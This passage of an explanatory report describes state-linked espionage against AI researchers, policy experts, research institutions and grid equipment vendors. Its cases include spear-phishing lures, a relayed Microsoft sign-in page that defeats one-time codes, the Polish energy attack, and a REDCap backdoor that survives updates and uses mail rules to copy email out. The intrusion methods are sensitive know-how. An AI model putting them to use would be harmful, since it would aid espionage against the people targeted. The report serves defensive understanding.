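# State-linked hacking of AI researchers and industrial control vendors

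## The targets, the intruders and the stages of an intrusion

State-linked hacking of AI researchers and industrial control vendors is mostly espionage, with some sabotage. Hackers who work for a government, or appear to, break into the accounts and networks of people who study, build or advise on artificial intelligence, and of companies that supply equipment and software for running power grids, pipelines and factories. "State-linked" means that someone, usually a security company or a government, has attributed the activity to a state, its contractors or a group serving its interests. These attributions may be wrong, and often come with no measure of confidence.

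From 8 July 2026, specialists in AI policy at American think tanks, universities and law firms received friendly emails from someone posing as Lynne Parker, a former senior official at the White House science office. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that some of the messages offered a seat on an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" that did not exist. Anyone who replied got a link to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), a report by the email security company Proofpoint, attributes the emails to a China-aligned group that the company calls TA419.

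IBM X-Force's *Trapping a Mustang Panda* (2026) describes the other case, in which intruders spent several days in a decoy network set up to look like a company specialising in technology for electricity grids. IBM's threat analysts, working with Deception.Pro, watched them type commands, look through the browser and the mail program, and test passwords without success.

Some hacking groups are interested in both AI policy and power grids. Proofpoint regards TA419's interest in AI as an extension of its older interest in defence, energy and foreign policy. IBM lists think tanks and policy groups among the usual victims of the group that entered its decoy.

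### Who counts as a target

"AI researchers" here includes staff at the laboratories that build models, academics, and policy specialists who advise on matters such as export controls or military use. The definition is broad because it follows the intruders' choice of targets. In February 2026, for example, TA419 posed as a senior employee of the AI company Anthropic to reach a policy analyst at a think tank.

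An industrial control vendor makes, installs or maintains operational technology (OT) for other organisations. NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT in its security guide as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Some vendors manufacture controllers or write supervisory software. Others are integrators, which assemble parts from several makers into a working plant, or maintenance firms, which often have remote access to their customers' sites.

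Headlines blur the difference between a break-in at a vendor and an attack on the vendor's products. In July 2026, US agencies warned that Iranian hackers were targeting Siemens and Schneider equipment (Poireault, 2026, *Iranian Hackers Target Siemens and Schneider Industrial Systems*). A month later, the National Security Agency, the cyber agency CISA and others warned of hackers targeting Siemens controllers (Kovacs, 2026, *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*). Both warnings concerned machines at customers' sites, and neither reported an intrusion into Siemens or Schneider. Such cases are marginal to this subject, but they help explain why anyone would want a vendor's manuals and passwords.

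### What a controller and a supervisory system do

The substation that connects a Polish wind farm to the grid is a good example. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national response teams, describes a typical one. A transformer raises the voltage of the power from the turbines to 110 kilovolts for the distribution grid. Usually nobody works at the site. Protection relays detect faults and cut off the affected part. A remote terminal unit handles remote control and monitoring, and a local screen displays its data for visiting engineers. A cellular router or some other link connects the site to the company that runs the regional grid, and a firewall lets maintenance staff connect remotely.

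Controllers work in a loop. A sensor measures a value such as temperature or voltage. The controller compares the reading with a target and calculates a correction, which an actuator, such as a valve or circuit breaker, carries out. In factories, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC). At a substation, the remote terminal unit does a similar job.

The supervisory system, called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), runs at a control centre and oversees many sites. It polls each site every few seconds or every minute, shows the readings to operators, and sends back commands or new settings. Local devices do not depend on it for everything. For example, NIST notes that a protective relay usually has its own programming and can act without instructions from the centre.

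An attack in Poland on 29 December 2025 illustrated this division of labour. It damaged remote terminal units serving wind and solar farms across the country. At least 30 farms lost contact with the grid operators, who could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

The same attack shows how much the security of such equipment depends on the firms that install it. The substations held devices from several makers, including Hitachi, Mikronika and Moxa, and the attackers got into many of them with default passwords. CERT Polska adds that firms in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across many facilities, in which case one installer's password list could give access to many sites. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers also tried, but failed, to log in to a heating plant's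 firewall with a username associated with the company that installs remote control systems at renewable energy sites. They may simply have picked up the username at the wind farm they came through. CISA has since advised operators to make integrators and suppliers enforce password changes, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

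### The stages of an intrusion

Outsiders know less about how attackers choose a target, the first stage of an intrusion, than about any other stage. They mostly infer the choice from who received the attackers' emails. Since at least April 2025, TA419 has emailed people at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan, and it appears to have chosen them deliberately. Other victims seem to have been attacked because they could be reached from a network the attackers had already entered. In Poland, attackers who had taken over a router at a wind farm used it to search the grid operator's private mobile network. They found a controller belonging to a plant that heats the homes of some 50,000 people and attacked that plant too.

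The next stage is the lure, the subject, document or invitation that gives the target a reason to respond. A deceptive message written for one person or a small group is called spear phishing. In May 2026 IBM found an email to Indian government recipients with an attached hydropower study made to look like the work of Nepal's foreign ministry. IBM X-Force rightly cautions against inferring the intruders' aims from the lure, since the study proves little more than that the sender expected Indian officials to open it. Some intruders don't need a lure. The attackers in the Polish case came in through internet-facing remote-access gateways that didn't require a second proof of identity.

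Intruders can gain first access in several ways. TA419's counterfeit page passes everything the victim types, including the one-time code, to the real Microsoft service, so the sign-in succeeds. Microsoft then issues a session cookie, a small file that identifies the browser as already signed in. TA419 keeps a copy, which gives it access without the password or the code. The group that IBM watched gets its victim to open what appears to be a document. This starts a legitimate application, which then loads a malicious component from the same folder. Analysts call this side-loading, and it appeals to intruders because the program the victim starts is genuine.

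A restart or a new password may end this sort of access, so intruders arrange persistence, meaning anything that keeps the access alive through such events. A very simple example is TA419's page, which automatically ticks the "Keep me signed in" box to make the stolen session last longer. IBM's intruders had Windows start their software each time the user logged on. That software included a backdoor, which lets an intruder return to a machine and control it. A remote access trojan, or RAT, is one kind of backdoor. The backdoor receives commands and returns results over a channel called command and control. Here the channel was an encrypted web connection labelled to resemble an ordinary browser, which makes it hard to distinguish from the rest of an office's traffic.

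Once intruders have a secure foothold, they explore, a stage also called reconnaissance, to find out whose machine they are on, who the administrators are and what else is on the network. In IBM's decoys, the intruders typed their queries by hand and made spelling mistakes. At a large Polish heat and power plant, investigators could tell that an intruder had been looking for industrial control systems in the spring and summer of 2025, because most of the machines the intruder opened from the plant's central server had "scada" in their names.

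Exfiltration is the copying of data out of the victim's network or accounts. IBM built a second decoy to resemble a state-level government agency. On their second day there, the intruders put recently modified documents into an encrypted archive and uploaded it to their own server.

Real cases do not always follow this order, and sabotage can follow theft. In July 2025 somebody copied the full database of user accounts from that large Polish plant. In December an intruder tried to erase the plant's computers, but security software blocked the attempt. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were responsible both times. The steps before theft and sabotage can look identical for months, so a quieter intrusion may be preparation for either.

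### Whose hackers, and under which name

Some state-linked groups are part of a government agency. The group best known as Sandworm belongs to Russian military intelligence, as TechRadar's *Google has a new way of talking about the latest cyber threats* notes. Others are contractors. SecurityWeek describes TA415 as Chengdu 404 Network Technology, a private company in Chengdu that works for the Chinese government. The loosest term, "aligned", means that the activity appears to serve a state's interests, without specifying who directs or pays the group. Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, notes that Proofpoint did not directly tie TA419 to the Chinese government, which has repeatedly denied conducting cyber espionage. Sources do not always keep these terms separate, though. IBM calls the group in its decoys both "China-aligned" and "state-sponsored".

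Analysts sometimes agree on which country was behind an attack but disagree on which agency. According to Rescana's *CERT Polska Report*, a summary on the security company's blog, CERT Polska attributed the December attack to a group linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security companies Dragos and ESET suggested that Sandworm, which is linked to a different Russian agency, may have been involved.

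A threat group is a set of intrusions that analysts believe one team carried out. Its name labels one company's evidence, and each company has different evidence because it relies on its own telemetry, the records it gathers from its customers' email, machines or networks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) gives this as the reason exact matches between companies' groups are rarely possible. IBM calls the group in its decoys ITG27, and previously called it Hive0154. IBM says the group's activity overlaps with what others report as Mustang Panda, Stately Taurus, Camaro Dragon, Twill Typhoon and Earth Preta. These groups may not match exactly, since two companies can have good reasons to draw the boundary in different places.

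Even a single company can have two names for the same group. Google had one list from its own analysts and another from Mandiant, a security firm it had bought, and began merging them in July 2026. Each new name has two words, and the second gives the group's origin or type. Russian groups get the word RELIC, Chinese ones CASTLE, North Korean ones NEPTUNE and Iranian ones ION, while criminal gangs of any nationality get COMET. Sandworm, which Google had listed as both APT44 and FROZENBARENTS, became SANDWORM RELIC. Google still labels activity in the early stages of investigation "UNC", for "uncategorized", followed by a number. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* explains how the company grades a link between new activity and a known group: "confirmed" for full confidence, "suspected" for high or moderate confidence, and "possible association" for low confidence. News reports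 seldom include these grades.

Microsoft and CrowdStrike, a large security company, began comparing their lists of hacking groups in 2025 and sorted out the overlaps for more than 80 of them.

### How cases become public

Most cases in this field come to light because a security company chooses to publish its findings, sometimes long after the hacking began. The first public report on TA419, for example, appeared on 1 October 2026, about a year and a half after the group's earliest known activity. Security companies also sell protection against the threats they describe, which is a reason to be cautious about how they characterize those threats, but little reason to doubt that the emails they report exist.

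Governments publish advisories, such as the American warnings of July and August 2026, and prosecutors sometimes file charges that describe an operation in detail. Journalists are the first to report some operations. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) covers a case in which suspected Chinese hackers sent emails in the name of John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China. The *Wall Street Journal* reported it first, and the committee then confirmed it.

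Intrusions also come to light through national response teams, but the one at the Polish heating plant, which the attackers reached over the mobile network, could easily have been missed. When a turbine stopped there on 29 December, contractors were doing maintenance work, and the plant attributed the stoppage to a mistake by them. It told CERT Polska for information only. The team investigated because it already knew of similar events elsewhere, and it needed more than three months to work out what had happened, partly because the attackers had wrecked the device they used to get in. Without those other events, the stoppage might well have stayed on file as a contractor's error. Nobody knows how many other intrusions have been recorded that way.

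What reaches the public is therefore a partial record, and investigators can observe different parts of an intrusion depending on the evidence they hold.

| Kind of evidence | What investigators can observe |
|---|---|
| Intercepted emails | The lure, the disguise and the people approached, but seldom whether anyone lost an account |
| Investigations of breached institutions | What intruders did in a real network, as far as the surviving logs go |
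| Malware analysis and court records | What a tool is able to do, and what prosecutors allege about the people behind it |
| Decoy networks | The actions of live intruders in close detail, in surroundings that are not real |
| Long-term tracking of groups | Habits and changes of method over years, provided that analysts have grouped the intrusions correctly |
| Experiments | How often people fall for a given message when researchers play the part of the hackers |
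| Published counts | Trends in what companies and governments have both detected and chosen to report |

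## Phishing emails sent to AI company staff and policy experts

Many organisations have a security company scan their incoming mail, and the company's analysts can search the resulting records across all its customers. Proofpoint analysed more than 3.4 trillion emails in the year to February 2025, and Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) counts about 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026. The two best-documented campaigns against AI specialists went to fewer than ten people each, too few for analysts to notice by watching for unusual volumes. They usually find campaigns this small because the sender reuses something the analysts have seen before, such as a server or a piece of malware.

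Targets occasionally describe an attempt themselves, and they are better placed than a mail scanner to know how it ended. Few have done so.

### SugarGh0st and OpenAI, 2024

In May 2024, somebody posing as a ChatGPT user with technical problems emailed people connected with a leading American AI organisation. The message came from a free email account and had a compressed folder called "some problems" attached. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* reported fewer than ten recipients and did not name the organisation. That October, OpenAI said it had been targeted. The two companies are almost certainly describing the same emails, since OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) gives the same name for the attachment and shows a redacted copy of the message that Proofpoint had supplied.

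The disguise suited the recipients, because a company with a very popular product hears from many users with problems, and such users might naturally send a folder of error messages. According to Proofpoint, the sender also showed an interest in reaching "technical personnel", so the recipients may only have been a way to reach someone else. Almost all the addresses in this campaign and the group's earlier ones appeared to be publicly available.

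The folder contained a Windows shortcut. Opening it ran a script, which displayed a Word document listing what looked like error and service messages from ChatGPT. The document was harmless and matched the sender's story. While the victim read it, the script used side-loading to decrypt and start SugarGh0st, a customised version of Gh0st RAT, an old tool that Chinese-speaking hackers typically use. SugarGh0st records keystrokes, takes screenshots, runs the intruder's commands and copies files out. To keep running after a restart, it added an entry to the Windows settings under a name that differs by one character from that of a genuine Windows program.

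Proofpoint's analysts were more struck by how carefully the sender had chosen the recipients than by the technology, which did not impress them. The shortcut was nearly identical to ones that another security team had published six months earlier, down to the false timestamps, and this version of the RAT accepted fewer commands than the older one. Mail filters may recognise reused files that researchers have already described, and that may have happened here.

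OpenAI says a "credible source" told it in May 2024 that the group was emailing its employees at their work and personal addresses. The company's security staff contacted the employees they believed to be targets and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of the corporate accounts. OpenAI seems to have learned of the blocked emails only because the source told it.

OpenAI reports no comparable check on the personal accounts. In the same disclosure, it states more broadly that the emails never reached "employee inboxes", but the evidence it describes concerns work mail. An employer normally cannot search its employees' private mail and has to rely on what they remember. There is no sign that anyone opened the attachment from a personal account, but OpenAI has not publicly ruled it out.

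The AI company was an unusual target for this malware. Cisco's threat research team, Talos, traces SugarGh0st to August 2023, when hackers used it against people in Uzbekistan and South Korea. Later versions used scanned government documents as decoys, mostly from foreign ministries and embassies. Talos infers from their contents, with low confidence, that the hackers were targeting ministries in Angola, India, Kazakhstan, Latvia and Turkmenistan, among others. Most of the scans do not appear to be available online, so the hackers may have taken them from earlier victims. A few decoys had an academic theme, including a conference registration form and the abstract of a research paper. Proofpoint had seen only a handful of SugarGh0st campaigns, against an American telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body.

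SneakyChef is Talos's name for the team behind the malware. Proofpoint calls the team UNK_SweetSpecter, which OpenAI shortens to SweetSpecter. The UNK prefix marks a cluster of activity too new for a numbered label.

The group had mostly spied on diplomats, but Proofpoint thinks it probably targeted an AI company to get non-public information about generative AI. Proofpoint points out that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 on American plans to restrict China's access to the technology. The report is unlikely to have prompted the emails, because Proofpoint first saw the malicious files on the same day, and Talos found that the hackers had registered the malware's control domain in March. The longer dispute over access to AI is a more plausible background, and a reasonable guess is that someone told an existing team to collect information about AI too.

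OpenAI also found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the phishing campaign, and it could read what their users had typed. They asked which themes would interest government employees, and what to name an attachment so that filters would not block it. They also asked for variations on a job recruitment message, and about software vulnerabilities, how to send text messages with a program, and how to get into the systems of a well-known car manufacturer. None of the examples OpenAI lists involves AI research, which again suggests a team with a broad set of tasks. OpenAI concluded that its 2024 models had given the hackers nothing they could not have found elsewhere.

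### TA415 and the programmer's remote connection, 2025

In July and August 2025, TA415 emailed specialists in trade, economic policy and relations between the United States and China who worked for the American government, think tanks and universities. None were AI researchers, but the case is relevant here because TA415 kept its access open with a legitimate tool that many programmers use every day, including those who build AI systems.

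Proofpoint's *Going Underground* describes two sets of lures. In July the group posed as the US-China Business Council and invited people to a closed-door briefing on American relations with China and Taiwan. It also posed as John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, and asked for comments on a draft law that would impose broad sanctions on China. The emails came from ordinary webmail accounts whose usernames contained the congressman's name and an imitation of the House of Representatives' domain. SecureWorld's *China-Linked APT41 Targets U.S. Trade Policy Stakeholders in Cyber Espionage* (2025), which calls the group APT41, reports that the emails coincided with US-China trade talks in Sweden.

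These emails usually linked to a file on a public storage service such as Dropbox. The file was a password-protected compressed archive, which is hard for automatic scanners to inspect. Anyone who unpacked it saw a shortcut, while the rest of the contents was in a hidden folder. Clicking the shortcut opened a corrupt PDF, and most people would probably have moved on, assuming the sender had made a mistake.

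In the background, a script downloaded part of Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software, directly from Microsoft. The program's remote tunnel feature lets developers work on a computer from somewhere else. The script opened a tunnel on the victim's computer and sent the hackers the code they needed to authorise the connection. They could then browse the victim's files and run commands. The script also sent them a description of the computer and a list of what was in the user's folders, which would help them decide whether the computer was worth searching further.

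The script created a Windows scheduled task that ran it again every two hours, under a name that sounded like routine Google or Microsoft maintenance. If the victim was an administrator of the machine, the task ran with the highest level of access. Changing the password or restarting the computer would not stop it.

This arrangement is awkward for defenders because most of the software is legitimate. The hackers' own software was little more than the script, which Proofpoint calls WhirlCoil. It ran on a genuine copy of Python, a common programming language, and both the tunnel program and the service that carried the traffic were Microsoft's. TA415 often hides in services that offices already trust, and has also passed commands through Google Sheets and Google Calendar. In September 2024 it used much the same tunnel technique against aerospace, chemical, insurance and manufacturing companies,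 so the method is not limited to trade specialists. An insurer could block these tunnels with little disruption, but that would be harder for a laboratory whose engineers depend on them, and an extra tunnel would also be easier to overlook on the laboratory's network.

Proofpoint does not say how many people received the emails, or whether any of them lost data.

### TA419 and the AI policy experts, 2026

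In February 2026, TA419 sent an email impersonating a senior Anthropic employee, with the subject line "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". The American military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was highly controversial at the time, so someone at the company might well have wanted an outside opinion.

In July, TA419 followed its emails in Lynne Parker's name with others in the name of Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert, according to *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026). Besides offering a seat on the invented advisory committee, the group asked recipients to contribute to a report on AI export controls and supply chains, supposedly for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations.

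*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that fewer than ten people received the emails. One was Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a centre on media, technology and democracy at the University of Pennsylvania. Parker said Engler was one of two people who got suspicious emails early on. She doesn't explain how she knew, but most likely the recipients asked her. Using a real person's name in a small professional field makes an invitation more believable, but it also lets the recipient check with that person.

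AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) describes the aim as stealing the experts' emails. Proofpoint interpreted the choice of targets as a sign of interest in how the United States makes AI policy rather than in the technology itself. That would distinguish TA419 from the sender of the SugarGh0st emails, who wanted to reach technical staff. TA419 has also registered web domains that imitate those of the Heritage Foundation, the World Economic Forum and the Japan-Taiwan Exchange Association, so it may be prepared to use more impersonations than the known emails suggest.

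The first email in each exchange was an invitation with no link or attachment. TA419 sent a link only to people who replied. Otto reports that the opening messages appeared designed to start a conversation and establish trust. A person who has agreed to look at a document expects to receive a link to it.

Starting with a polite invitation also has technical advantages. Filters that look for malicious links and files don't flag it, and a reply confirms that the address is in use and that its owner is interested. Only the few people who reply see the fake sign-in page, so security companies have fewer chances to discover and block it. Reading the replies and answering them convincingly takes patience, but it is not much work for fewer than ten targets.

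Hackers linked to other states do the same. Paul Hastings' *Chinese Cyber Actors Impersonate House Committee Chair*, a briefing from an American law firm, notes that the Iranian group Charming Kitten routinely poses as journalists or scholars, and sometimes stages a conversation among several invented people. North Korea's Kimsuky group has posed as a reporter seeking comment from think tanks and academics.

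### How a relayed sign-in page captures a session

Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, often a six-digit code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is usually not enough to log in. TA419 got around this by putting its own page between the victim and Microsoft, a technique called an adversary-in-the-middle attack.

The link in the second email first opened what looked like a loading screen for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. In the background, the site checked that the visitor was human, as many ordinary websites do. The check would also have kept out the automatic scanners that security companies use to inspect suspicious links. Visitors who passed saw what appeared to be a OneDrive folder of a few documents.

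Clicking on a document made the page display a fake Chrome window with a Microsoft sign-in form. The page drew this window inside itself using a modified version of Frameless BitB (short for "browser in the browser"), an openly available tool. The fake window's address bar can show any address the hackers choose, so people who check the address before typing a password may find nothing wrong. The true address is in the real browser's address bar, at the top of the screen.

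When the victim types a password, the hackers' server passes it to the real Microsoft service, which accepts it and requests a code. The fake window shows the same request. The victim enters the code from a phone, and the server submits it within seconds, before it expires. Many organisations add other sign-in conditions, and Markovic reports that those checks would also pass. Microsoft has no obvious reason to reject the sign-in, since the account's owner is answering its prompts.

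Microsoft then sends the session cookies, which mark a browser as already signed in, to the hackers' computer, because that computer made the connection. The victim may notice nothing, and changing the password afterwards helps only if the service also cancels open sessions.

TA419 had added its own component, which shows the operators each sign-in live and how far the victim has got. This fits a group that handles a few people at a time. The relay itself is common, so a relayed page is poor evidence that a state is involved. *Proofpoint Impersonation* (2025), a notice from the University of California, San Francisco, warned staff about a phishing service for hire that steals Microsoft 365 passwords and cookies and gets past multifactor authentication. The service's customers had been sending emails that looked like security notices from Proofpoint.

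### Sign-in methods that resist it

A one-time code shows that somebody has the right phone. It isn't tied to the website where the person types it, so it still works when a relay passes it on. The same is true of codes sent by text message and most prompts that ask the user to tap "approve".

Mascellino reports that Proofpoint recommends passkeys. A passkey is a pair of matching cryptographic keys. The website keeps the public key, and the private key stays on the user's phone or computer, or with a password manager. When the user signs in, the website sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature. The user doesn't type a password or code, so there isn't one to give away to a phishing site.

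Passkeys protect against relays because each one belongs to a single web domain, and the browser will only use it there. TA419's drawn window may fool a person, but the browser checks the address of the page it has actually loaded and has no passkey for that address. Forwarding Microsoft's random number to the victim would not help the hackers either, because the browser includes the domain in what the device signs, and Microsoft would reject a signature containing the wrong domain.

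Hardware security keys, small devices that plug into a computer or tap against a phone, resist relays in the same way if they use the same standard, FIDO2. Smart cards with a digital certificate can also resist relays, because the card helps set up the encrypted connection to the real site and the relay has no card of its own.

Passkeys offer limited protection if an account still accepts a password and a code as a fallback, because hackers can build a page that asks for those instead. People can also be confused about passkeys. Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues (2026), in *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise*, describe intruders who used the subject of passkeys to deceive people and take over their accounts. An employee who has just heard that the office is changing how people sign in is likely to expect a message about it.

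A passkey would not have stopped SugarGh0st or TA415's tunnel either, because both run on the victim's own computer, where the user has already signed in. Defending against them depends on blocking the file before it runs or detecting it afterwards.

Proofpoint also advises likely targets to treat an unexpected approach about their field as a possible first step in an attack, and to check it through a separate channel. A phone call to Lynne Parker, using a number that did not come from the email, would have exposed the advisory committee as fake at once.

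### The campaigns compared

| | SugarGh0st, May 2024 | TA415, July and August 2025 | TA419, February and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | People connected with one AI company | Specialists in trade and US-China relations | AI policy experts |
| Lure | A ChatGPT user's request for help | A closed-door briefing; comments on a sanctions bill | Feedback on military use of Claude; an advisory committee; a Senate report |
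| Number of targets | Fewer than ten | Not published | Fewer than ten |
| Tool | A RAT in an attached archive | A remote tunnel in a genuine programming tool | A relayed sign-in page |
| Known outcome | Blocked in work accounts; unknown for personal ones | Not published | No confirmed compromise |

In each lure, the sender asked the recipient to do a normal part of their job, whether helping a user or commenting on a bill. It is hard to train people to ignore such requests because, for example, a policy analyst's job includes answering strangers' questions about policy.

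In the row for tools, the hackers' own software seems to shrink from year to year. SugarGh0st was a full RAT, TA415 needed only a script, and TA419's page installed nothing on the victim's computer. (Stan also mentions files carrying malware in the TA419 campaign, but the fuller accounts by Markovic and Otto do not.) This may not be a trend, because the three groups were different and wanted different things. A hacker who wants email can get it from the cloud account without controlling a laptop, but one who wants files from an engineer's machine may still need malware or something like TA415's tunnel.

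### What mail records miss

A security company sees only its own customers' email. Proofpoint's account of the Moolenaar emails covers targets in government, think tanks and universities, while Axios also lists business groups, Washington law firms and at least one foreign government. If these are parts of one operation, as seems likely, Proofpoint saw only some of it. For the same reason, the figure of fewer than ten targets for TA419 is probably a minimum.

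Personal accounts are a larger gap because they have only the protection their provider offers, while a company like OpenAI has a security team and several layers of filtering. The hackers behind SugarGh0st wrote to OpenAI employees at both their private and work addresses. A private mailbox may also contain a draft its owner sent home or messages arranging a job interview. Many policy experts have several affiliations and more than one address, and some work alone.

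Hackers can also avoid email. Microsoft found that in the second quarter of 2026, phishing spread further into workplace communication platforms, where people may be more willing to trust what they read. An approach that begins by email can also move to a phone call or private chat as soon as the target replies, leaving only a short, friendly exchange for the mail scanner to check. TA419's opening messages would have looked just as friendly to anyone who didn't see the link that followed.

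The scanner detects little of what happens after a click. Otto notes that Proofpoint did not say whether TA419 had compromised any accounts. InternetUA's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand report on a Ukrainian news site, adds that specialists had found no confirmation of a successful break-in and that the activity could be larger in scale. Proofpoint described the follow-up link and the sign-in page in detail, so at least one conversation may have got as far as the link, but its analysts may equally have found the page by tracing the group's web domains.

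If somebody did sign in, the evidence would be in the account's records. Microsoft and the victim's employer can see these, but a mail scanner usually cannot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues show that such records can reveal what intruders do after signing in. The intruders they followed used the victims' multifactor authentication to keep their access. They then searched the organisation through Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to query Microsoft's cloud services, before moving on to email and to files in OneDrive and SharePoint. Nobody has published comparable findings for any of the AI policy experts whom TA419 approached.

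## Investigations inside breached research institutions

Investigators with access to a victim's servers and accounts can often work out what happened after the intruders got in, which mail scanners rarely show. Google investigated a China-linked threat group that had broken into research organisations in the United States and Canada. Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026) call the group UNC6508 in *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*. They drew on the work of Mandiant's incident responders and on information some victims shared with them.

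The victims include hospitals, academic medical centres, military health institutions, professional advocacy groups and health regulators. Together they employ thousands of people and have research budgets in the billions of dollars, for work that ranges from molecular discovery and drug trials to military readiness. Few of them would call themselves AI organisations, but the intruders looked there for email about AI, among other subjects.

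Most of the published detail comes from one victim, a medical research university, where Google traced the group's activity from September 2023 to November 2025.

### Entry through a research server

UNC6508 got in through internet-facing servers running REDCap (Research Electronic Data Capture), a web application that medical researchers use to build surveys and store study data. Vanderbilt University created REDCap, and hospitals and universities across North America use it.

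Whitsell and colleagues classify the entry as an attack on a flaw in a public web application, but they could not confirm which flaw. They saw the group probing several organisations' servers for old versions of REDCap. The software lets administrators keep an old version running alongside the current one, so a promptly updated server could still have a vulnerable copy. CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that's been lurking in networks undetected* reports that REDCap received several patches in 2023 for critical flaws that could let an outsider run commands on a server. That timing is consistent with a break-in that September, but nobody has shown that the group used one of those flaws.

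The intruders at the university apparently didn't need a lure. The people whose email they later copied did not have to do anything, and some of them may never have used REDCap, so teaching them to recognise suspicious invitations would not have helped. TA419, by contrast, got nothing from an AI policy expert until that person answered an email and signed in to a fake page. The unknown first step at the university could have been a phishing email to somebody who ran the server, but nothing Google has published suggests this.

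Once on the server, the group looked for the passwords that programs use to reach databases and other services. It also installed a web shell, a small hidden page through which it could upload files and get back in. About three months later it added its main malware, which Google calls INFINITERED. Google doesn't explain the delay, but the group may still have been writing the malware, since it works only with REDCap and the university is the earliest known victim.

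### How INFINITERED worked

The group inserted INFINITERED into three of REDCap's own files, with a different part of the code in each. The application apparently carried on working as usual.

The first part kept the malware in place through software updates. An update normally replaces altered files with clean ones, so the group altered the file that carries out the update. When an administrator installed a new version, this file opened the update package, copied the malicious code into it, and let the installation continue. The new version was therefore compromised from the start and would infect the next update in the same way. The malware took extra steps on servers hosted in Amazon's cloud, where it might otherwise have disappeared.

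Updating the software might well close the hole that the intruders used, but it would not remove the intruders. Whitsell and colleagues recommend searching REDCap servers for traces of the malware as well as patching them.

The second part recorded the username and password whenever somebody signed in to REDCap, encrypted them with REDCap's own encryption function, and hid them in the database table that tracks users' sessions. An administrator who glanced at the table would probably have taken them for ordinary entries. Users had no way to notice either, because they were typing their passwords into the real login page, whereas TA419's victims could in principle have spotted the wrong address in their browsers.

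The third part was a backdoor that accepted commands through browser cookies. It ran every time anybody loaded a page and checked the visitor's cookie. If the cookie began with a secret string of characters, the backdoor decrypted the rest and treated it as a command. Otherwise it did nothing. The intruders could use it to run programs on the server, query the database, copy files in either direction, and collect or delete the stored passwords. Because the commands arrived as ordinary visits to a busy website, someone monitoring the network would have had trouble picking them out.

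Since the backdoor could query the database, the group could presumably have read study data too, including patient information. Whitsell and colleagues don't report that the group did so.

### The mail rule

More than a year after the break-in, the group signed in to an administrator's account with credentials it had captured through REDCap. Whitsell and colleagues call these credentials "overlapping", which suggests that someone used the same password for REDCap and the administrator's account. The Hacker News notes that Google does not describe the exact path. Google's advice to protect administrators with a second proof of identity suggests that this account had none, or had one that the group could get around. If the account had accepted only a passkey, the captured password would have been useless there.

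The administrator's account gave the group control over content compliance rules, which scan an organisation's email for particular content and act on any message that matches. UNC6508 used these rules to send email out of the organisation. Google's *Enhance rules for advanced email content filtering with predefined detectors* says the rules are normally used to find sensitive data, such as credit card or passport numbers, so that the organisation can quarantine, reject or modify the message. A hospital might use one to stop staff from emailing patients' details to outsiders.

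The group created a rule named "Patroit", presumably a misspelling of "Patriot". The rule checked sent and received messages against a list of keywords and other patterns and blind-copied each match to a Gmail account the group controlled. Such rules apply by default to everyone in an organisational unit, so one rule could cover many mailboxes. Google disabled the Gmail account when it discovered the scheme.

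Intruders have long set up forwarding in individual mailboxes. Whitsell and colleagues had not previously seen a China-linked group do it with a rule for a whole organisation, and many defences were designed for the older method. trackr.live's *Gmail Content Compliance* (2026) explains that the usual checks were looking in the wrong place:

- A check of each user's forwarding settings would have found nothing, because the rule was in the administrator's settings.
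- Security software on laptops had nothing to detect, because nothing ran on them.
- Monitoring of the university's outgoing traffic would have missed the copies, because Google's servers made and sent them.

A blind copy is also invisible to the sender and the other recipients. The group signed in to the administrator's account and the Gmail account only through US internet addresses, including a hacked router's, so the logins didn't appear to come from a suspicious country. It had obtained the Gmail account from a service that creates accounts in bulk, and used it for nothing else.

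The Next Web's *A built-in Google Workspace feature became a Chinese espionage group's favourite exfiltration* (2026) says that the technique leaves almost no forensic trace on the mail system. That is fair for the copied messages but somewhat misleading about the rule that copied them. Any administrator who opened the right settings page could have read the rule, and the log of administrators' actions should show when somebody created or changed it. The article recommends checking that log as well as the current rules, which is sensible because an intruder can delete a rule after using it.

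Even organisations that already monitor the log could miss a new rule. According to trackr.live, Google was replacing the relevant log entries with a new kind and planned to retire the old ones after August 2026. An automatic alert that looks only for the old entries could then stop working unnoticed.

### What the search terms covered

The Hacker News reports that the list contains nearly 150 keywords, search terms and email addresses. Whitsell and colleagues sort them by subject, and SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Target Medical, Military, and AI Research in North America* lists more categories. The right-hand column below is guesswork, because Google has not described any of the copied messages.

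| Subject | What the intruders wanted | What might have matched at a medical university |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI, as part of a wider interest in advanced technology | Medical AI projects, but also newsletters and event notices |
| Uncrewed systems | Drones and other uncrewed vehicles | Very little, except mail with engineering partners |
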